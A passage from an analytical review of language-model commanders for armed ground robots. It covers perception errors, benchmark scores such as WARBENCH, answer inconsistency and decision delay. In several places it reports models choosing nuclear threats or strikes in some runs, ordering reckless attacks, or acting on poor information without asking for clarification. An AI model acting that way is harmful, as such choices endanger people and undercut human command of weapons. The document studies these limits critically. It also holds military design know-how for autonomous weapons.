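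Some of the perception scores mean less than they appear to. None of the 15 vehicles in the rejection test was a tank, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Barkley and colleagues did not measure how often the models rejected real tanks. They kept only clips in which the detector had found something, so the experiment could not count missed units. The models did not have to give positions either, so the experiment mostly tests whether they could judge a vehicle's type and status after the detector had found it.

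The shared reports also contained errors. Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote them, had misjudged 5% of vehicles in the damage test and 10% in the type test. For that model, the second round was also little more than a repeat of the first. Swapping the reports is still useful because it showed that Gemma3-12B needed better perception, which better tactics would not have provided.

### What the newest models can do

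The largest models of late 2026 are far better at this than those in Wang and colleagues' commander. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, level with people at 95.8, while the next best model scored 89.1. On reasoning in three dimensions or across several views, Astra scored 89.6 and people scored 94.1.

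Astra lagged further behind people in counting, scoring 82.7 against their 94.0. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which VLMs struggled to give exact counts of about five or more objects. A five-against-five fight has ten combatants. Rasheed and colleagues report that having the model point to each object before counting helped.

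The widest gap that matters to a battlefield commander was in finding a described object in an overhead image, where Astra scored 26.4 and a specialist model scored 75.5. Targets in such images are often tiny. In *Drone-PUR*, 90% of the marked regions each cover less than 1% of the picture.

*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the commander's job. It tested 30 models on more than 35,000 questions about real drone images of vehicles. Twelve representative models all did worse with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted 30 degrees below the horizon, and Astra scored about 12 points lower. Astra also scored about 16 points lower on images from the highest flights (80 to 120 metres) than on those from the lowest (up to 40 metres). These averages cover eight tasks, some of which hardly matter to a commander, such as guessing the hour of the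 photograph. But Wang and colleagues assumed this kind of view, from a camera high above the battlefield and pointing straight down.

Some errors are also consistently in one direction. Wu and colleagues tested 22 general-purpose models on their drone images, though not GPT-6 Astra. The models they asked to count objects without multiple-choice options undercounted in 67% to 90% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled vehicles heading up the image as heading down 64% of the time, and when one object was at another's right rear, it labelled the position as right front more than half the time. On spatial judgement overall, the best of the 22 scored 36%, compared with 96% for people and 25% for random guessing.

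Taking more pictures helps with errors that vary from one picture to the next. When Zhou and colleagues had Astra identify the make and model of vehicles from several views and combined its answers by vote, its score rose by 12 points, but only to 26 out of 100. Voting does not correct a consistent bias, so a commander whose model tends to undercount will still underestimate the enemy after taking more pictures.

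### Models small enough to carry

Small models have kept up on some of these skills and fallen far behind on others. The table compares Astra, set to a low level of reasoning, with three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on Zhou and colleagues' questions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for nearly correct answers on counting, heading and distance.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | ACE-Brain-0.6-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Cosmos-Reason2-2B |
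|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting vehicles | 57 | 66 | 57 | 37 |
| Marking a vehicle given its place in the image | 83 | 69 | 75 | 53 |
| Vehicle heading | 77 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Distance from the camera | 71 | 34 | 37 | 2 |
| Finding the same vehicle in another image | 97 | 76 | 18 | 5 |
| Overall (17 tasks) | 60 | 43 | 36 | 14 |

The 9-billion-parameter models match or beat Astra at counting and are not far behind at marking vehicles. All three small models do about as well on heading as random guessing, which would score roughly 6. Heading matters a great deal in Wang and colleagues' arena because a robot can attack only what is in its field of view. A commander that misjudges a red robot's heading may send a blue robot directly into the red one's field of view.

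ACE-Brain scores a respectable 76 for finding the same vehicle again, but its chance of matching every vehicle in a scene falls as the number of vehicles grows. If errors were independent, it would match all ten vehicles in a scene about 7% of the time, compared with 72% for Astra.

The same gap appears in estimates of depth, the distance from the camera to a surface. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports an average error of 0.31 metres for Astra and 0.95 metres for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The larger error is nearly equal to the attack radius of a robot in the arena.

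Quantisation explains little of the difference, at least down to 4 bits. *EdgeVLN* (2026) describes a navigation model whose original version was too big for the memory of a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. A 4-bit version fitted and completed 57.3% of test routes, against 57.7% for the original, but a 2-bit version completed 46%. *LoopQ* (2026) reports unchanged task success for robot models at 4 bits, with memory use cut by a factor of two to three. Both papers measured task completion, which could hide small errors in describing positions. Memory still limits the use of the better small models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, ACE-Brain needed about 30 gigabytes at its peak, nearly four times what Barkley and colleagues' laptop had.

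Training on drone images helps more, but unevenly. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy from 53% to 70%, above the 66% of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model they tested. Accuracy rose from 35% to 78% on vehicle heading, but only from 37% to 40% on judging where one object lies relative to the front of another. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a team at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model that had failed every simulated flight. Its success rate rose to 31%, and it outperformed the largest models in real flights.

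Another remedy is to check each description against a separate object detector, which could catch missing, invented and misplaced units. *Aerial-R1* (2026) warns that general-purpose detectors fail on aerial targets smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels and then introduce new errors. The specialist model's large lead over Astra in overhead images suggests that a detector trained for the purpose would do better. It would still not show whether a vehicle was working unless its developers had also trained it to do that.

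Astra and its closest rivals are too large to run on a ground robot, so a team would need a radio link to use them. With a working link, the team could often reach an officer too. The case for delegating command to a model is strongest when jamming cuts the link, but then the team has only the models it carries, and without special training those can barely tell which way a vehicle is facing.

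## How decisions degrade when conditions change

A commander with a perfect description of the battlefield can still give bad orders if the situation is unlike those it learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Wang and colleagues' commander trained only on fights with five robots a side, so even its tests with seven and nine a side were a distribution shift.

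At the depot, several conditions could change at once. In a warehouse with an upper floor, a red robot could be directly above a blue one, which a flat map cannot show. Blue might have three robots against eight, or meet a red robot with a longer-range gun. Smoke could hide half the yard, or a second sensor could place the missing red robot somewhere else. Halfway through the fight, the lieutenant's superiors might decide that holding the road for a convoy matters more than destroying the red team.

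A change of goal is particularly difficult for this commander because its orders depend only on the description of the scene, and every training example had the same aim, to eliminate the red team. An engineer could add "keep the road open until the convoy has passed" to the description, and a general-purpose language model would probably take some account of it, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether theirs would.

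### Copying the rules or going beyond them

The training examples came from eleven rules with fixed thresholds for distance, danger and cost, in an arena where no robot can hit anything more than a metre away. A model trained on them has never seen a robot 5 metres away pose an immediate threat. If red had a gun with a 20-metre range, the model would probably keep the old spacing and lose robots in the open. It has also learned that the last blue robot retreats when it faces several opponents, which would be wrong if that robot were holding a road for a convoy.

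The preference training that followed probably reinforced these habits, because it would have ranked an answer as the worse of two if it was cleverer than the rules allowed.

However, the language model also learned from a huge body of writing before it saw these examples, and it might combine what it learned from both. Wang and colleagues offer the encirclement of two red robots as evidence of this. But their fifth rule already has one blue robot contain a hidden target while another supports it from a distance or from a different direction. The model may have added only the use of this tactic on two red robots at once.

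The win rates may be stronger evidence. The trained commander beat the rule-based opponent far more often than a blue team following fixed rules did. If those were the same eleven rules the model learned from, which is unclear, the model outperformed them. A direct test would run the rule program on every position from the commander's fights, find the positions where the two gave different orders, and play out both sets of orders.

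### Nine models in 136 conflicts

*WARBENCH*, which researchers at universities in Hong Kong and Hangzhou published in March 2026, tests a much wider range of conditions. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945. When a war was too large, the researchers chose a single engagement, such as the Handan campaign in the Chinese civil war. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised. The stricter of their two checks for memorisation worked only on open models.

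In one scenario, based on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena in Chad, the model commands about 400 infantry and four tanks with 18 shells between them. Rebels in a six-storey building have cut its supply road, and a crowded maternity hospital stands just behind the building. The model must write a detailed plan to reopen the road. It works entirely from text, so the benchmark tests its decisions but not its ability to read maps or camera images.

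Three language models mark each plan against a checklist, and the average of their marks is the plan's score for decision quality. A plan can earn three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops, and the total is divided by ten to give a score between 0 and 1. All three judges are also among the nine models under test. The researchers compared automated judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but the detailed results concern legal violations and give little evidence of how well the judges assess tactics. The researchers also did not play out the plans, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that a plan would work 80% of the time.

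The table shows scores for seven of the nine models. The last two columns compare fights between nearly equal forces with fights in which one side was more than three times as strong.

| Model | Open ground or desert | Cities | Ratio up to 2:1 | Ratio above 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
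| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Every model did worse in cities and in unequal fights, and the weaker models lost a larger share of their score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% lower in cities than on open ground, Llama-4-Maverick 25% lower and Llama-3.2-3B two thirds lower. The three small models, the only ones that would fit on a vehicle, scored below 0.25 everywhere except on open ground. The model that writes the orders in Wang and colleagues' commander is about the same size, but it was trained specifically for its arena, while the three small models had no training for these scenarios. In very unequal fights, models often withdrew too early or ordered reckless attacks.

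The researchers suggest that cities overload the models with civilians, protected buildings and blocked lines of sight. They also suggest that the models do best in conventional wars between states because so much of their training text describes such wars, which would make the weaker results elsewhere a case of distribution shift. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 in conventional wars and 0.75 in hybrid conflicts, where it is harder to tell who is fighting. But cities are harder for people to fight in too, and no human officers took the test, so the scores don't show whether the models did worse because the problems were unfamiliar or because they were more difficult.

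DeepSeek-V3.2's answer to the N'Djamena scenario reads well but makes little military sense. It relied on a fake radio warning that government helicopters were taking off to attack, even though, according to the same plan, a dust storm had grounded them. It also divided 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 pairs of snipers and observers.

### Missing and contradictory reports

The researchers then deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only slightly with 20% deleted, from 0.84 to 0.82, then to 0.74 with 40% deleted and 0.52 with 60% deleted. Beyond 40%, models tended to base their plans on whatever simple facts remained. For example, if the text still gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned the terrain or the civilians, they often just compared the numbers.

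Contradictory information lowered scores more than missing information. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.36, to 0.48, when 40% of the tactical details were replaced with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, compared with a fall of 0.10 when the same proportion was missing. The conflicting reports reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.17 to 0.06. Models usually picked one version of events and ignored the other. An enemy may plant such reports, but sensors can also disagree without any deception.

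Some of this decline was inevitable, because a planner without most of the briefing cannot tell which targets matter. More worryingly, the models did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. The scoring did little to encourage this, since it has no category for recognising that the information is too poor to act on.

If the pattern holds for the commander at the depot, putting a robot in the wrong place on the map could do more harm than leaving it off. The perception model in Wang and colleagues' system makes both kinds of error. But the language model receives only one description, so its input would contain a contradiction only if that description were inconsistent.

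*WARBENCH* asks for a single plan per scenario, so it cannot show how a model copes when its goal changes or its earlier mistakes affect later decisions. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, is closer to a continuing fight. Fifteen models played 54 matches with only part of the map visible. If a model gives an invalid order, such as one to a unit that no longer exists, the game discards the order and the model loses one of its three actions for that turn. A model commanding real robots would likewise waste orders if it lost track of which robots still worked.

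### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Five of the nine models in *WARBENCH* have a mode for reasoning at length before answering. Using it raised their decision quality by only 0.01 to 0.03, far less than the loss from moving the fight into a city. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 0.84 to 0.85. Compliance with the law of war improved more, by 3.8 percentage points on average. *WARBENCH*'s analysis of the written reasoning suggests that this mode reminded models of constraints without making them better tacticians.

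Quantisation made the small models worse. When precision was cut from 16 bits to 4, Phi-3 Mini's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12, Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.17 to 0.10 and Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.19 to 0.15. Most of the loss came in the step from 8 bits to 4. The navigation and robot models in the previous section, by contrast, lost almost nothing at 4 bits. Writing a plan with many dependent parts may be more sensitive to small errors than following a route.

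The result does not rule out 4-bit models, because the researchers quantised only models that already did badly at full precision. Eight gigabytes of memory can hold either 4 billion parameters at 16 bits or 16 billion at 4 bits, and the benchmark did not compare such a pair. The larger model might well be the better commander. In Barkley and colleagues' much easier test, a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters picked the correct target every time.

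All these scores come from tests in January and February 2026. Companies have since released much stronger large models, so the top scores probably understate what the best models can now do. This is less clear for small models, because Qwen3.5-4B did no better than Phi-3 Mini, which was two years older. A more recent benchmark, *MA-Bench* (2026), covers operational planning, the level of command above tactics.

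### What one brigade left to its staff

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models in a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026) is the transcript of a June press briefing by the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. Each section of the brigade staff had trained its own bot on army doctrine and the brigade's procedures. Over ten days, drones generated more than 25,000 reports, nearly two a minute, and the intelligence section's bot helped the staff make sense of them.

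The models also sped up paperwork. The brigade could send its battalions a first warning of a new mission less than half an hour after receiving orders from division. Bell said orders for a defence normally come out at about the time the opposing force begins its reconnaissance, but his were ready 72 hours ahead. The staff spent much of the time they saved testing plans, a little over four hours on average, and had the models look for weaknesses.

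The brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action because, Bell said, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He also refused to let them write the commander's intent, which states the purpose of an operation, because he considered that his own responsibility. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, AI experts and some in the military often promote developing courses of action as a major use for the technology.

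Bell's account is valuable because it comes from a unit that used the models under pressure against a skilled opponent, but it is still one officer's judgement. He did not name the models, describe any bad plans they produced, or say whether the brigade had tried them for planning before ruling out that use. The benefits are also hard to attribute to the models, because the brigade brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment to the same exercise.

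*WARBENCH* seems to contradict his judgement. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.81 for plans in mountains and forests. But the benchmark describes the terrain in words. A scenario might state, for instance, that rebels on the upper floors cannot see into the hospital, while a brigade's planners would have to work that out themselves from maps and drone pictures.

Newer multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, are probably much better at reasoning about three-dimensional space. GPT-6 Astra came close to human performance at this on the benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues compiled. Bell's remark that models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" is therefore out of date for the best models. It still looks about right for models small enough to run on a robot, since those in Zhou and colleagues' tests could barely tell which way a vehicle was facing. It is still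 unclear whether the best models can develop a good course of action. A planner must judge whether a machine gun on a ridge covers the road below, and also how long a platoon will take to reach that ridge and what the enemy will do meanwhile. An army could test this by giving a staff and a model the same map and mission, and having officers grade the plans without knowing who wrote them.

### The same scene, a different order

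A model's orders can also change when conditions stay the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In an early study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five models advise a president during a naval crisis and collected 20 answers at a time to the same prompt. They scored the difference between answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). On this scale, replacing words with synonyms produces a difference of about 0.08, and changing the meaning produces about 0.37. Each model's answers to the same prompt differed by more than a change of wording could explain. For most of the models, rephrasing the prompt with randomness turned off could change the advice more than repeating the same prompt with randomness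 on.

Newer models have improved but still answer the same question inconsistently. *The Prompt War* (2025) put 128 short scenarios about military intervention to several models, 100 times each, and found that some models' answers varied much more than others'. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Three of the models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often when added sentences stressed the danger to the state and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

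These were strategic decisions. A tactical commander makes simpler choices, but many more of them. A 200-second fight in Wang and colleagues' arena has room for about 13 decisions at 15 seconds each. If a model repeated its usual decision 90% of the time, it would repeat all 13 decisions in only about a quarter of reruns, even if everything else in the fight were identical.

The most recent models show the same weakness in civilian work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general research tasks. Each model ran each task five times, and consistency was calculated as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models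 and had improved little in two years, although accuracy had risen a lot.

Under the formula, two commanders with the same average win rate can differ widely in consistency. One that wins 80% of its fights might have an 80% chance of winning from every starting position, which gives a consistency of 0.36. Another might always win from four fifths of the positions and always lose from the rest, which gives 1. An officer could learn to avoid the second commander's losing positions, but could not do this with the first, whose chance of losing is the same from every position.

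Rabanser and colleagues also found that models chose similar actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. That variation would matter at the depot, where the plan works only if Blue 1 and Blue 2 open fire before Blue 3 and Blue 4 leave the yard.

Lowering the temperature does not fully remove this variation. The researchers set it to zero wherever the model allowed, but results still varied because servers process many requests together, which changes tiny rounding errors and can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. A model running alone on a vehicle could avoid that cause, but it would still be sensitive to wording. In a two-model commander, the first model writes the description that the second acts on. If the first writes "near the east wall" in one description and "beside the eastern building" in the next, the second may give a different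 order although nothing has moved.

Some models tolerate errors in their input. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu gave GPT-4 situation reports with misspellings and with distances in millimetres instead of nautical miles, and it gave much the same advice as before. But the test covered only one simple air strike and two altered prompts. GPT-4 also corrected one of the errors from its knowledge of the Patriot missile's range, and it could not use such background knowledge to correct an enemy robot's position.

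Some variation in decisions can be acceptable. Two different plans may both be good, human officers disagree with one another, and an opponent can exploit a commander that always does the same thing. Neither of the crisis studies measured how consistent people would be on the same questions. But unpredictability isn't useful when a model orders a retreat in one run and an attack in the next with no reason to vary its orders.

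Designers can use the variation by asking the model several times and comparing its orders. Shrivastava and colleagues note that other researchers already use disagreement between answers to detect hallucinations. If the model orders an attack three times out of five and a retreat twice, the program could choose a cautious default or call the lieutenant. This takes more computing and may add delay. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same bad decision every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

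## Decision delay in a moving fight

Decision delay is the time between the capture of the image a model is given and the moment its order takes effect. Asking the model for its orders several times, or letting it reason for longer, adds to this delay, and the robots keep moving in the meantime. A commander with a long delay can therefore send its robots to the wrong place even if it describes the battlefield perfectly and chooses sensible orders.

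### The parts of the delay

At the depot, the delay begins when the overhead camera takes a picture. Software turns the picture into a map, the vision-language model describes the map, and the language model starts writing the orders once the description is complete. Having a person check the orders before they go out by radio adds to the delay. Each robot may then have to brake or turn before it can follow them.

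*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, estimates the time for one decision as the number of model calls multiplied by the time per call, including any tool use and network traffic. Wang and colleagues' commander makes two calls, one to each model. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) explains that the delay grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so most of the time is probably spent generating text. That would help explain why decisions took longer in the larger fights, which had more robots to describe and more orders to write.

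A model's response time is only part of the delay. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response latency, which ends when the answer arrives, from "action age", which ends when the action takes effect. The picture behind an order also keeps ageing while the robots follow the order. If a commander needs 15 seconds per decision and takes a new picture only after sending its previous orders, the picture behind each order is 15 seconds old when the robots start to follow the order and 30 seconds old when the next order replaces it.

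An order can therefore suit the picture the model saw but be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose the picture shows the red robot driving north through the yard, so the model sends Blue 3 and Blue 4 through the yard. By the time they get the order, the red robot has turned round and is waiting at the narrowest point. A test on still pictures would find no mistake, because the model described the picture correctly and its plan suited it. Delay also does harm before the new order arrives. If the missing red robot comes round the wall, Blue 5 still has only its old order, which is to keep watching.

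### Fifteen seconds in a 30-metre arena

Against the rule-based opponent in Wang and colleagues' arena, the full system took a mean of 15.43 seconds to make a decision. A robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second can travel 30.9 metres in that time, about 31 times the attack radius. Obstacles and turns would stop most robots from getting that far, but the picture would still be a poor guide to a moving robot's current position. The delay would have to be half a second or less to keep every robot within one attack radius of its pictured position.

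About 13 decisions would fit into a 200-second fight, with the last arriving just as time ran out. The untrained single VLM took 33.48 seconds per decision against the RL opponent, so it would have made about six.

These figures matter only if the simulated fight continued while the models were working, and the paper does not report whether it did. The paper also does not define decision time. The earlier section it cites for its measures covers only the survival rate, the driving rate and the decision gain index. Decision time could include the whole interval from the picture to the robots' response, or only the time the two models took to answer.

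If the simulation kept running while the model decided, blue won 83% of its fights with about a dozen sets of orders, all of them out of date when they arrived. Much of the close fighting must then have depended on the robots' automatic engagement of nearby opponents and on whatever chose the one-third of their actions that did not come from the model. If the simulation waited, the 15-second delay did not affect blue, and 83% is the win rate of a commander that decides instantly. The model would probably do worse with real robots, and the paper gives no way to estimate how much worse.

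The evidence is mixed on whether the fight continued while the model was deciding. Wang and colleagues write that faster responses led to higher survival rates, which makes sense only if the fight continued. But the untrained VLM's surprisingly good results would be easier to explain if the fight paused for each decision. Pausing is also the usual practice. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, note that most work on language-model agents assumes that the environment changes only when the agent acts.

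### What a paused simulation hides

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compared ways of organising a team of defenders against intruders, with language models choosing tasks for both sides. The paper reports that the simulation paused for every model call and counted each call as only 0.1 seconds of simulated time. The real calls took a median of 2.0 seconds with a low-cost model and 5.7 seconds with a stronger one.

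The researchers had a good reason for the pause, since they wanted to compare the teams' decisions without differences in server speed affecting the result. They acknowledge that a deployed team would have to cope with the delay. But the pause favoured the stronger model. Each model decided once per simulated second, or up to 40 times in a 40-second fight. At real speeds, with one call at a time, the low-cost model would have made about 20 decisions and the stronger one about seven.

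*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of pausing a simulation while a model decides. Eight VLMs guided a simulated agent along 36 crowded city routes at a nominal 2 metres per second, the top speed of the robots in Wang and colleagues' arena. Each model travelled each route twice, once with the simulation paused during its decisions and once with it running.

The agents reached their destination 91.3% of the time when the world paused for the model to answer and 94.1% when it kept running. But without pauses, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip, and the share of trips completed without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. About 84% of the collisions without pauses happened while a model was still working on its answer. The models were told whether the world would wait, so their instructions also differed slightly between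 the two conditions. The arrival rate alone would have hidden the increase in collisions, and a win rate could similarly hide the losses taken to win.

Pausing the game can also change which model scores best. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a fast decision model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports a similar reversal in contests between models.

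But speed alone was not enough. None of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 17 points. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 timed web tasks and games. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, but only 14% and 24% with it running. GPT-6 Astra did best with the clock running, completing 44%. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 32%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds and the models every 3 to 11 seconds.

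All of these tests used games, websites or city streets, so they cannot predict how much delay would hurt a tactical commander's performance. They do show that a result from a paused simulation is weak evidence of real-time performance. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* recommends that researchers report whether the simulator pauses, how long each decision takes, how old the observation is when each action takes effect, and how the system performs in a world that keeps moving.

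### Fast controllers under a slow planner

The most common remedy is to give the slow model only decisions that can wait. In Ullah and colleagues' simulation, the language model chose a task, such as pursuing an intruder, and a conventional controller adjusted the defender's motion every 0.1 seconds. The controller could steer around an obstacle without waiting for the model. But if the task was out of date, the controller would still carry it out.

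*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a sidewalk robot that relies less on a VLM's choice of path as that choice ages. A fast planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, and the VLM picks one of them a few seconds later. The planner then favours current paths that resemble the VLM's choice, with a weight of exp(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the age of the choice and *τ* is usually 3 to 5 seconds. In simulation, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time even with a 5-second delay. When it instead followed the VLM's last choice until the next one arrived, its success rate collapsed once the delay passed 2 seconds.

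This would not help a commander that takes 15 seconds. With *τ* at 5 seconds, advice that is 15.43 seconds old has less than 5% of its original weight, and with *τ* at 3 seconds it has about 0.6%, so the fast planner would in effect be in command. A tactical plan may stay useful for longer than a choice of path, so a designer could let the plan's weight fade more slowly, but the robots would then follow outdated orders for longer.

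Peng and colleagues also send the VLM a new query every second without waiting for earlier answers. This shortens the gap between orders, but each order is still based on information as old as before. A commander with a 15-second delay would have about 15 queries running at once, which is more practical on a large server than on a computer inside a robot.

The drawback of this remedy is that the fast program makes more of the decisions. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a shooting game in which a small language model picked a target about once a second and a set of rules aimed and fired. The combination hit with every shot, but the accuracy came from the rules. With armed robots, the fast program could also decide when to fire, and the model's readable orders would not explain that program's choices.

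Wen and colleagues had one copy of a language model plan at length while a faster copy read the unfinished plan as it chose each move. As time pressure increased in three simple games, the score of an agent that only planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while the combined agent's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The combined agent requires enough computing power to run two models at once.

### Smaller models and shorter answers

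Using a smaller model or compressing it, for example by quantisation, gives faster answers but usually worse decisions. The best balance between speed and quality depends on the task. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, had language models of different sizes and compression levels play the fighting game Street Fighter. Win rates rose as the models got faster, then fell once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in speed. In simulated share trading, where bad decisions did more harm, speed mattered less.

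*The Speedup Paradox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Tsinghua University, measures how outdated a decision is by multiplying the delay by the rate at which the surroundings change, the same calculation that gave the 30.9 metres above. In one simulated catching task, a small control network succeeded 98% of the time with no delay, but only 59% with the delay of a low-power onboard computer. A faster version that did less computation succeeded 95% of the time in both cases. The best setting also changed with the hardware, so the model that performs best on a laboratory computer may be the wrong choice for a vehicle.

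A small VLM can answer quickly but choose worse paths than a planner with no VLM. Peng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Wang and colleagues' commander uses to read the map, without the further training it received for that role. It took 2.7 seconds to choose a path, compared with 11.8 seconds for a version ten times its size. Its paths were on average 2.27 metres from the human operator's, compared with 1.20 metres for the larger version and 1.64 metres for the fast planner with no VLM. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was fast and accurate, at 1.7 seconds and 1.21 metres, but it runs on Google's servers and so needs a communications link.

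A model can also save time by writing less. If it gives its order before the explanation, the robots can act at once. In *CombatVLA*, Chen, Bu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this in action games and stop before the explanation. It ran about 50 times faster than earlier game agents, whose delays could exceed a minute. However, the model can no longer reason in writing before it decides, and if it never writes the explanation, the lieutenant and any later investigator will not have one to read.

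Models that have learned to reason at length perform badly when their reasoning is cut short. When Wen and colleagues did this, the model often produced no valid action, and it scored 0.01 in a setting where a model without long reasoning scored 0.39. More reasoning can also be harmful. In Xu and colleagues' hardest setting, raising reasoning effort above the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. Raising Claude Fable's effort from medium to a higher level increased its response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, but its progress per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

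A slower model can do some of the reasoning before the fight. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failed games, practise alternatives with the games paused, and write instructions for later games. With these instructions, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and its decisions during play did not depend on the slower model. But such instructions help only when the situation resembles one the slower model has studied.

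Developers can also train a model with the delay it will have in use. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a world that kept moving for 3 seconds before each action. The trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 17.8 for the untrained model under the same delay. Wang and colleagues trained their commander on answers that an expert system chose from the positions in the current scene, so it learned which order suited that scene without accounting for what would happen before the order arrived.

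### Predicting where the robots will be

The last remedy is to give the model an estimate of the battlefield as it will be when the order takes effect. Wang and Chen took this approach in the paper they presented at a Chinese control conference in May 2026. According to the abstract, their commander with trajectory prediction beat the baseline methods on win rate and "strategic efficiency" and was robust under various kinds of uncertainty. The abstract gives no figures and omits how long the delay was, how far ahead the system predicted and how the opponents behaved. The researchers now appear to treat delay as a problem to solve, but the abstract alone does not show that they have solved it.

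The simplest prediction assumes that each robot keeps its speed and direction. Ullah and colleagues' defenders used this method to project forward the last known positions of intruders they could no longer see. It works well over short periods, but its error can grow with time. If a robot moving at 2 metres per second makes a right-angle turn just after the picture is taken, the prediction is off by 2.8 metres after one second and by about 42 metres after 15 seconds, which is more than the length of the arena.

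Errors in perception make this worse. The system must compare a robot's positions in at least two pictures to estimate its speed. If the pictures are one second apart and each position is off by half a metre in opposite directions, the estimated speed is off by 1 metre per second. Over 15 seconds, that adds 15 metres of error to the robot's predicted position, even if the robot never turns. The system can also predict movement for a robot that has been destroyed since the last picture.

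Blue's own robots are easier to predict than red's, because the commander knows what it told them to do. Red's movements depend partly on what blue does. If blue always sends a robot to where it expects red to be, a red team that notices this can drive towards the road until blue commits, then turn into the yard. The prediction would be wrong because blue had acted on it. A long delay makes this feint easier, since red may have 15 seconds or more before blue's next order takes effect.

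Blue could instead consider several routes red might take and choose an order that is acceptable for all of them. That order would usually be more cautious than the best response to any single route, and considering more routes would lengthen the delay. Fixed opponents like those in Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments do not learn how blue predicts them, so blue could have a high win rate against them despite this weakness.

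## Opponents who jam, deceive and adapt

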